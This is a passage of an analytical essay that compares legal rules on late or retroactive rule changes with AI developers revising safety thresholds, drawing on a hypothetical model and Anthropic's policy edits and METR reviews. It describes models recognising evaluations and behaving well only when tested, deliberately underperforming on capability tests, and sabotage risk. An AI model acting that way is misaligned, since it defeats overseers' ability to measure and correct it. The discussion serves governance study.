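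The developer could also finish testing only a few days before launch and then object that any new requirement comes too late. Kagan's question about Texas applies to this case, because a party that created the time pressure has a weak claim to protection from it.

Voter confusion has no close equivalent in AI safety testing. Millions of people need to know where and how to vote, and some may give up if the rules keep changing, but almost none of Heron's customers need to know its pass mark. Engineers and outside testers do need to know it, and a company can brief them in an afternoon.

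Election rules also have no safer direction in which to change. A longer deadline for postal votes helps some voters and perhaps one party, while a shorter one may help another, so it makes sense to bar late changes in either direction. Tightening a safety standard makes it more cautious, so it can make sense to allow late tightening but not late loosening. The case for freezing election rules is therefore only a weak argument against tightening a safety standard late. The argument would be weaker still if it required near-certainty before any late tightening, as Kavanaugh's "entirely clearcut" test does for late election changes, because tests for biological danger seldom provide that.

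The Purcell principle transfers least well to AI releases. It restrains outside judges but leaves the state free to change its rules late, even when the state's ruling party stands to gain. Applied to Heron, it would stop a regulator from adding a requirement shortly before launch but let the developer rewrite its own policy that same week. One argument for giving states this freedom is that voters can punish a legislature, but the public can't vote out a company's board.

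ECOWAS's consent exception looks more promising, but it depends on parties competing for the same seats. A change that unfairly helps one party will hurt another, which can refuse consent. AI developers, by contrast, might all welcome a looser biology standard, since each would save money and the public would bear most of the risk. Consent would be a stronger safeguard if it came from those who gain nothing from the model's release, such as independent scientists or a government testing body.

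Deschler's advice to settle the last workable date early would suit AI developers too. Before Heron's first test, its developer could publish how many weeks it would need to add each major safeguard. If a regulator later asked for one, both sides would have an estimate that the developer made before it knew the test results.

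## What courts say about new rules for past or pending conduct

The Purcell principle concerns changes made before an event. Courts also have much older rules for changes made after people have acted or while a case is pending. Heron's developer could face either kind of change. A legislature might adopt a stricter security standard three months after Heron goes on sale, or a regulator might change the pass mark halfway through the biology test.

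### Late punishment and late mercy

The US Constitution bans ex post facto laws, which punish people under rules made after they acted. The classic definition comes from *Calder v. Bull*, a 1798 Supreme Court case about an inheritance. A Connecticut court had rejected Normand Morrison's will. That decision gave the Calders a right to his property, and the time to appeal had run out. The state legislature then set the decision aside and ordered a new hearing, where the court approved the will and the property went to the Bulls. The Supreme Court let the result stand because it read the ban as protecting people from punishment, not from losing property.

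Justice Samuel Chase listed four kinds of law that the ban covers. After someone has acted, a legislature may not make an innocent act criminal, treat a crime as more serious, increase the punishment, or relax the rules of evidence to get a conviction. The English Parliament did the last of these in 1696, when it condemned Sir John Fenwick on the word of one witness although the law required two.

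Chase did not object to late changes that soften the criminal law, such as pardons. The common law went further and treated the repeal of a crime as ending punishment for earlier acts. After Prohibition ended, for example, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of cases still in progress. Congress has reversed this default for its own statutes, so federal offenders often benefit from a late change only if Congress provides for it.

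In Calder v. Bull (1798), the Connecticut legislature had ordered a second hearing knowing who had won the first. A developer might be tempted to repeat a safety evaluation in the same way. Justice Chase thought that laws taking away settled rights were generally unjust, even though the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws didn't cover this one.

### Damages, refunds and fines

Outside criminal law, legislatures have more freedom to change the consequences of past acts, but American courts assume that a new law doesn't do so unless the legislature makes that clear. Barbara Landgraf worked at a factory in Texas, where a colleague sexually harassed her. A judge found that the harassment was unlawful but that the law gave her no right to damages. Congress created such a right in 1991, while her appeal was pending. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply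 it to her case.

The justices ask whether a new law would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions. If so, the court applies the law only to later conduct, unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. The justices accepted that retroactive laws can serve good purposes, such as correcting mistakes or stopping people from evading a law just before it passes. But they wanted Congress to decide openly that the benefits were worth the unfairness.

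Government agencies have less freedom than Congress to apply new rules to past conduct. In 1981 the US health department changed how it calculated hospital wage costs for Medicare, the public insurance programme, without first asking for comments as the law required. A court struck the change down. In 1984 the department followed the proper procedure, reissued the rule with effect from July 1981, and demanded more than $2 million back from seven hospitals. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency can't backdate a rule unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

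Justice Antonin Scalia added that if agencies could fix their mistakes this way, they could ignore the required procedure without consequence. The same applies to a company's own procedure. If Heron's developer could raise the pass mark without asking its board, release the model, and then get the board to approve the change effective from the day of the test, requiring the board's approval would no longer protect anyone.

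Sometimes an agency changes how it interprets a statute, even though the statute stays the same. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, issued guidance in 2001 that treated brief, isolated swearing or nudity as less likely to be indecent. The singer Cher swore once on a live Fox broadcast in 2002, and in 2003 ABC showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004 the FCC decided that a single expletive could be indecent, and later applied its stricter approach to both earlier broadcasts. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, or about $1.24 million in total.

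In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the FCC's indecency decisions against broadcasters because they had no fair notice that fleeting expletives or brief nudity could break the law. Fair notice lets people know what the law requires and stops officials from enforcing a vague rule however they like. The FCC hadn't fined Fox, but the justices still thought the finding mattered because it could hurt Fox's reputation and count against it in a later case.

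In 2009, the same court had upheld the FCC's change of policy as reasonable, though it hadn't yet considered the constitutional objections. An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

### Fuller's reasons for stable rules

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained in *The Morality of Law* (1964) why retroactive rules are objectionable even when their content is good. He described eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. One is to make rules retroactive. Law is supposed to guide what people do, and nobody can follow a rule that hasn't been written yet. Another is to change the rules so often that people can't plan around them. Fuller thought the two did similar harm, because in both cases people gain little from checking the rules before they act.

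He did allow for exceptions. Suppose a state makes marriages valid only if the certificate carries an official stamp, but then fails to print the stamps, and couples marry without knowing that anything is wrong. A later law validating their marriages is retroactive, but it repairs a failure of the legal system and protects people who acted in good faith.

Fuller did not think people had a right to keep the rules they had relied on. If they did, he wrote in a passage quoted in the Supreme Court's *Landgraf* opinion, the law would be "ossified forever". The justices give the example of someone who starts building a casino just before the state bans gambling. That person loses money because of a past decision, but the ban isn't retroactive because it forbids only future gambling.

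Fuller's argument for constancy applies quite well to AI developers. Outside testers and safeguard engineers must plan around a company's policy. They would struggle if it changed as often as Anthropic's did after its 2026 rewrite and if each version altered what they had to build. Small clarifications do much less harm. Fuller's reasons therefore support making fewer changes and giving advance notice, but not freezing the policy.

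### New rules for existing products

Scalia called the casino owner's kind of loss secondary retroactivity. His own example was a tax on future trust income, which could apply even to trusts people had set up when such income was tax-free. Similarly, the health department could have used its new wage formula for future payments, even if the hospitals had signed long-term contracts relying on the old one. He thought a court could still reject such a rule as unreasonable, for instance if it made a large past investment worthless.

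Safety regulators use this power often. In December 2010 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission approved a standard that banned the sale of drop-side cots, which have a side that slides down and had been linked to the deaths of more than 30 infants. From June 2011 shops could no longer sell the ones they had in stock, although those cots had been legal when they were made. The fuel-tank rule of 2001 went further by making manufacturers review airliners already flying, but neither rule made earlier sales illegal.

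An agency can sometimes go further by announcing a standard while deciding a case. In the late 1930s the managers of a utility company, Federal Water Service Corporation, bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering how to reorganise the company. No rule forbade this, and the SEC found no fraud. But the SEC refused to let the managers exchange those shares for a stake in the new company, as other shareholders could, and allowed them only what they had paid plus interest. The Supreme Court rejected the SEC's first explanation in 1943 but accepted a second one in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947).

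The majority reasoned that an agency can't foresee every problem, may not yet have enough experience to write a general rule, and may face problems too varied for one rule. A new standard has to apply to someone first. The agency must therefore weigh the harm of applying it to past conduct against the harm of a result that defeats the statute's purpose. Justice Robert Jackson, in dissent, objected that the managers had broken no rule that existed when they bought their shares.

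*Chenery* is the best legal support for keeping safety standards open, since the majority's reasons closely resemble Anthropic's for giving up fixed tests. But the majority also wanted agencies to use rules for the future "as much as possible", a passage Scalia quoted in his separate opinion in the hospital case. The SEC was also judging other people's conduct and gained nothing from the result, whereas a company that invents a standard while assessing its own model has a stake in the result.

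The managers in the SEC case and the broadcasters in the FCC case both faced a standard that was new to them, but the outcomes differed, probably because of what each agency had led them to expect. The SEC had never told managers that they could buy shares during a reorganisation, whereas the FCC had published guidance suggesting that a passing expletive was unlikely to get a broadcaster into trouble.

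### Changing the standard for a pending application

A recent dispute over e-cigarettes is closer to a model release, because the companies were waiting for a safety decision. According to the question presented in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2024), a maker must show that selling a new tobacco product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA turned down several makers of flavoured products because it found their evidence too weak.

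The makers complained that the FDA had changed the test after they applied. WLF, a legal group that supported them, says in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) that the agency told companies they could leave out certain information and then rejected them for leaving it out. An appeals court agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo", according to the National Law Review.

In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding the denials "sufficiently consistent" with the FDA's earlier guidance, in the words of the Congressional Digest's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The guidance was ambiguous and full of caveats, so the makers couldn't treat it as a firm promise. They also couldn't rely on a guess that the FDA would be lenient. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes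 Justice Samuel Alito's view that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is "not a 'serious reliance interest'". The justices left open whether the FDA's failure to read the makers' marketing plans had affected the outcome.

The ruling makes sense for a product that needs permission to be sold, because the maker must show that the product should be on sale. The ruling also gives a regulator a reason to write vague guidance, because vagueness makes it harder to prove that the regulator changed its mind. A developer writing its own safety framework has the same incentive.

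### How a trial hardens

Civil courts make changes harder as a case goes on, rather than freezing everything at a single point. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can revise its claims quite easily at the start. Rule 16 then requires the judge to set a schedule, which a party can change only for good cause and with the judge's consent. Judges usually ask whether the party worked diligently and still couldn't meet the deadline. Shortly before trial, the judge may issue a final pretrial order that settles matters such as the issues and the witnesses. The judge may change that order only to prevent "manifest injustice".

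| Stage of the case | What a party needs to make a change | A similar rule for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One free amendment within about three weeks, then permission that judges give freely | The developer can revise its test plan before the first informative test |
| After the schedule | Good cause and the judge's consent | It can replace a test that proves unworkable, if an outside body agrees |
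| After the final pretrial order | Manifest injustice | It can correct the scoring only if a serious error would otherwise decide the result |
| After judgment | One of a few narrow grounds, such as new evidence that the party couldn't have found in time | It can reopen a failed result only because of facts that nobody could have known earlier |

This would suit AI testing better than a fixed date, because testers often find flaws in a test while running it and could fix them at the good-cause stage. The diligence requirement would also stop a developer from ignoring a known defect for months and raising it only after Heron had failed. If the answer key for the biology test was wrong on two questions, the developer could correct it at any stage where the errors affected the verdict, but couldn't use that as a reason to move the pass mark to 70.

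In a trial, though, a judge decides whether the reason is good enough, and an opposing lawyer argues that it isn't. A developer that decided its own requests would probably always find good cause.

Trial procedure also becomes harder to change for both sides equally, because each needs time to prepare for the other's arguments. A safety process shouldn't work that way. If a tester finds Heron's shortcut to a weapon the night before launch, the developer should be able to investigate without anyone first having to prove manifest injustice.

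Courts take a similarly practical approach when procedural rules change during a case. According to the Supreme Court's footnotes in *Landgraf*, a new rule about filing complaints doesn't affect a complaint already properly filed, and a new rule of evidence doesn't force an appeals court to order another trial. For Heron, this approach would mean using an improved testing method for the remaining tests without repeating the finished ones. That is reasonable for tests that Heron failed. But if it passed a test under a method the developer now knows was too weak, the old pass is no longer reassuring, and repeating the test may take only a few days.

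### Why the asymmetry reverses

Criminal law blocks late severity and tolerates late leniency for two reasons, and both point the other way for a developer's safety standards.

One concerns which mistake is worse. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold Heron back whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

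A late finding might raise that probability from 5 to 15 per cent. That is enough to delay the release, but it would be absurd to punish anyone on that evidence. The ten-to-one ratio is only an illustration for AI, and people who think delay does great harm would choose a lower one. But the threshold for holding Heron back stays below 50 per cent as long as releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one.

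The other reason is that the state both writes the criminal law and prosecutes people under it, so it could use a late change to get the conviction it wants. With a voluntary safety framework, the developer writes the standard and judges the result, while the public bears much of the risk. In both cases, courts should be most suspicious of a late change that helps whoever controls the rule, which means a harsher rule from the state or a looser one from the developer. Chase made a related point in 1798, when he gave a law that makes a man "a judge in his own cause" as an example of what no legislature should pass.

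Relaxing a rule after the fact can also do harm in ordinary law, because the legislature can know exactly whom it is helping. The footnotes in *Landgraf* cite James Madison's worry that retroactive laws let influential people gain at the expense of the less informed.

The argument from power changes when a government sets the standard, because the developer is then somewhat like the accused, and officials could tighten a rule to hurt a company they dislike. The justices in *Landgraf* gave that kind of retribution as a reason for distrusting retroactive laws. Developers therefore need more protection when a government tightens a standard late than when they do so themselves, since they have notice of their own decisions.

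### What the developer can fairly claim

Suppose Heron lawfully went on sale in March, and in June the legislature required stronger protection against theft. If the legislature fined the developer for sales between March and June, it would be punishing conduct that was legal at the time. If it required the new protection for any model offered for sale from September onward, it would restrict only future conduct, even though the developer trained Heron long before. The developer could ask for enough time to comply and could object if the rule was unreasonable, but would have no right to keep selling Heron under the old standard.

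This gives governments a lot of power over models that run on the developer's own computers. A shop can't easily get back a cot after selling it, but Heron's developer provides the service again with each request, so a new rule can take effect for every user on the same day. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, it couldn't withdraw the copies. A duty to do so would violate another of Fuller's principles, that law shouldn't demand the impossible. The legislature could still regulate the companies that keep offering those copies.

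A new condition for release can also penalize a developer for past conduct, even if it formally governs only the future release. Suppose that a week before Heron's launch, a regulator requires test results from partly trained copies, and the developer kept none. No amount of work could now meet the requirement. The regulator should accept other evidence about the same danger, such as a more thorough test of the finished model.

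Fair notice matters most when a government enforces a company's own promises, as California can now do. If a developer's framework requires only a "holistic judgment", a court may well doubt that the developer had notice of what would count as a violation. Flexible wording could therefore let the company clear the model and later make a fine hard to justify. A regulator could avoid some of this problem by announcing its interpretation in the first case without imposing a penalty, then enforcing it from then on. The FCC announced a new interpretation this way in 2004, when it ruled against NBC over a single expletive by the singer Bono but didn't fine the network. It then made the mistake of applying that interpretation to broadcasts from before the ruling.

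## Do tests and thresholds chosen in advance still measure the danger?

The disagreement between people who want standards fixed early and people who want them kept open is partly factual. They disagree about whether a test or threshold written months before a release still measures the danger when the model arrives. If Heron's 200 questions still separate dangerous models from safe ones, its developer loses little by committing to them. But if models change so much within a year that the questions no longer do this well, the developer has committed to a threshold that is a poor measure of danger.

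### How fast models outgrow tests

Mathematics gives some of the clearest evidence of how quickly models can outgrow a test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

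Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from more than 100 fields, has lasted a little longer. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8 per cent. Later that year leading systems scored about 25 per cent, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but the model was allowed to use tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

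Tests of how well models work independently have become outdated just as quickly. In 2024 Anthropic was checking whether its models could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR estimates the length of software task each new model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. Its estimates, as listed in the newsletter Understanding AI, rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By that measure, within about fourteen months a test built from two-to-eight-hour tasks would have been too hard for o1, informative for GPT-5 and too easy for Opus 4.6.

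### What a high score still tells a developer

None of these tests measures danger directly, so a near-perfect score does not show that a model is dangerous. Suppose one in five models at Heron's stage is dangerous. When the biology test is new, 95 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones score above 60, so a score above 60 raises the chance that Heron is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 70. Two years later, 99 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of safe ones score above 60. The same score now raises the chance only from 20 per cent to about 21, so the developer learns almost nothing from it about whether Heron is dangerous.

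A failed safeguard test, by contrast, means the same thing however clever the model is. If testers disguise a dangerous request in 100 ways and Heron's filters let 12 of them through, the developer knows that the filters have a flaw and what to fix.

Saturation therefore weakens the case for early standards less than it seems to. A developer that keeps its old pass mark has to add safeguards to any model it can't clear. This is expensive and may frustrate many vaccine researchers, but it prevents the developer from selling a dangerous model without safeguards. Saturation becomes a problem when the developer retires the saturated test without an equally strict replacement.

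### When the tests for automated research ran out

Anthropic reached that point with its tests for automated AI research. The worry is that models could do much of the work of building their successors, bringing on every other danger sooner than anyone has prepared for. In March 2025 the company set two thresholds. The lower, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning growth in computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

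By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its models were scoring close to the top of its tests in this area. Some of the company's heaviest users estimated how much the model had increased their productivity. The median estimate was that it had doubled, and the average was that it had more than tripled. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

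Anthropic didn't want to rely on those assessments alone. If a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of what the threshold would have required without saying that the model had crossed it. This is a fairly good response to a test that has stopped working, but it depended on Anthropic volunteering.

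The evidence that replaced the tests was weaker. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, none of which outsiders could see. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

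In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

This history supports the people who want flexibility in one respect, since a fixed test would have been useless for measuring this danger by early 2026. But the judgments that replaced fixed tests are the kind that someone with a stake in the result can most easily skew, and METR's complaints are about this looseness.

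### Models that recognise a test

A test can also stop measuring the danger because the model recognises it as a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR raised the concern that this awareness could weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour. One reason Anthropic gives for not guaranteeing low sabotage risk is that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

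Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10 per cent of situations of a certain kind, but it recognises 80 per cent of the test scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see harm in only 2 per cent of cases, so the model will pass if the limit is 5 per cent. A capability test can also understate the danger if a model deliberately does badly. That would be worse for the developer, because it relies on low scores to rule out a danger.

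Publishing a test in advance makes it easier for a model to recognise, since the questions can end up in the next model's training data. But a developer can commit to a test without publishing its contents. It could publish the pass mark and scoring rule, give the scenarios to an outside body before training ends, and have that body write new ones to the same specification for each model. The developer would still be bound by its commitment, and the test would contain less that Heron could recognise. This wouldn't help with a model that can spot artificial situations in general, but neither would waiting until the day before release to write the test.

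### One threshold in four versions

Thresholds are supposed to last longer than tests because they describe the danger itself. But Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research three times since March 2025, each time in 2026.

Version 3.0, in February, dropped the entry-level threshold and kept a form of the higher one. Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed once a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar.

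In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning and set out two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress. A doubling from hiring or buying more chips wouldn't count.

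The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of growth. If computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one. Because growth compounds, the target is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

That standard is hard to meet if AI speeds up only the research. With computing power still tripling, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, which means making three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve 9-fold and the combined gain would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of ordinary combined progress.

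In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition again in version 3.4. The pace must now also be double the fastest that the company has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem *likely* to lead to greater acceleration, where before it was enough that it *could*. The company explained that it had been asked about a case where progress was steady or slowing overall but would have been far slower without AI. It decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.

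The table applies the three 2026 wordings to invented cases. In each case, progress on an index averaged 10 points a year in 2018–2024 and, unless otherwise noted, Anthropic would expect the same rate today without AI.

| Case | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers are twice as productive, and the index rises 15 points a year | Arguably crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
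| The index rises 10 points a year but would rise only 5 without AI | Probably not crossed | Arguably crossed | Not crossed |
| It rises 20 points, almost entirely because of extra chips | Probably not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| It rises 20 points because of AI, but had once risen 12 a year for three generations without it | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| It rises 20 points because of AI, had never sustained more than 10 without it, and seems likely to speed up | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

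A decent argument for the July change is that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, models improve no faster than before, and safety teams have as much time as they had. But a company in that position would already depend on AI for half of its progress. If the slowdown then ended, the pace could quickly double, and the April wording would have given some warning of that.

Anthropic wrote on its updates page that the April clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy. But in the policy's change log, it reported "some substantive changes" to this threshold, made to better reflect the original intent. Based on the table, the change log seems more accurate.

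### What METR measured

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing, and let it interview about fifteen staff. In early November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

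The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

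Other measures of the same company gave very different figures. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were each adding more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence.

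These figures can all have been reported honestly. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes that half 12 times faster, the whole week's work goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes no less time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in code, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. So a developer that fixed a threshold in advance as "ten times the output" would have crossed it by one measure and been far below it by another. A threshold for this danger has to specify the measure as well as the number.

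Even with METR's figures, it is unclear whether the July wording is met. If the old pace was 1, the present pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Anthropic is then moving only 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI, and would need a pace of 2.4 to be moving twice as fast. At the top of METR's range, a pace of 3, the pace without AI would be 1.4 and the ratio about 2.1, which is enough.

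But Anthropic may not mean the rule to work this way. If the comparison already removes everything AI contributes, then AI must have caused the entire doubling, and the second condition, that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it, would be unnecessary. That condition makes more sense if the comparison is with the old trend. On that reading, the pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and the threshold is probably crossed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it looked that way from her reading of the report and the policy. Informed people could still disagree about what the threshold meant after three rewrites.

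METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason for secrecy is reasonable, but it means that only Anthropic and its chosen reviewers can apply the threshold.

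### "Less than two" or "roughly two"

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in its August risk report, which described the company's models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

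METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, and the public wording made a borderline case sound settled.

The criticism has limits. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, but that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

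### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. On 26 October, in the first version of its prospectus, it wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

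The day before, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. He adds that it makes sense to count expectations because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling will find out late. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had failed to notice one earlier acceleration until afterwards.

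A threshold that counts as met once a company expects to reach it gives early warning, as a standard fixed in advance is supposed to do. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. The filing does not say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the material Anthropic had redacted from METR's report included forecasts for future models.

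### A repaired rule or a moving line

The timing of the three edits looks suspicious. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold fourteen days after admitting that it struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached it. It narrowed the remaining threshold on 8 July, one week before the date its August report would cover, when one of its indicators was close to two. An outsider who saw only these dates and results would conclude that Anthropic changed its thresholds whenever a model came near them.

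The content of the edits is less damning. The February wording was ambiguous, and Anthropic fixed it within six weeks. The April version made the threshold easier to cross in some ways because it specified that expected acceleration counts, and Anthropic eventually crossed the threshold on that basis. A company determined never to cross its own threshold would not have written the rule that way, and would hardly have declared the threshold crossed four months after narrowing it.

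However, the declaration is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because after the February rewrite, making it no longer risked triggering a pause. GovAI notes that a company that crosses this threshold now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. The company also faced legal risk if it misled investors about something this important. Karnofsky would reply that the rewrite was meant to make such declarations easier, and the November statement is at least consistent with that.

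No edit is known to have reversed a published verdict. Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 under the wording that preceded the February rewrite. The November verdict would have been the same under the April wording, because anything that meets the July definition of dramatic acceleration also meets April's. But the February rewrite removed the requirement to judge later models against the entry-level threshold, just as it was becoming uncertain whether models met it.

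August is the doubtful case, because a model can fall short of the July definition and still meet April's. Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI. If that faster pace lasted three model generations, the July edit added it to the baseline for measuring later progress, as in the fourth row of the table. Readers cannot tell from the public documents which comparison produced the figure of 1.97. But if it was July's, and the pace Anthropic expected without AI was just 2 per cent below the July baseline, the same data would have given 2.01 under the April wording.

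If Anthropic had declared the threshold met in August, it would have had to get an outside review of its heavily redacted report, but not to pause. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review anyway but had not. METR's review of the section on automated research came out nearly twelve weeks after the report, so the edit may have given the public less notice and perhaps a less complete review. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by stating in the August report whether the threshold was met under each wording.

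## Do developers change their standards because of evidence or convenience?

Anthropic's edits to its automated research threshold may have corrected the standard or weakened it, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. The company also made two other changes within two weeks of a major launch, and OpenAI loosened a requirement by reinterpreting its existing text. If developers change standards because of evidence, some changes should make launches harder, and the reasons should hold up whatever model is about to ship. Changes made for convenience should mostly loosen requirements that the next model might have failed.

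### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without its filters. The standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. Until 14 May 2025, it explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of the policy then excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

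The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer can request an hour's access each quarter to repair a server. The old wording required the developer to protect the weights against her unless she was a highly skilled agent of a state, while the new wording dropped that requirement even if she was an ordinary employee with gambling debts. The developer still had to guard against staff without such access, but they are the least able to steal a model.

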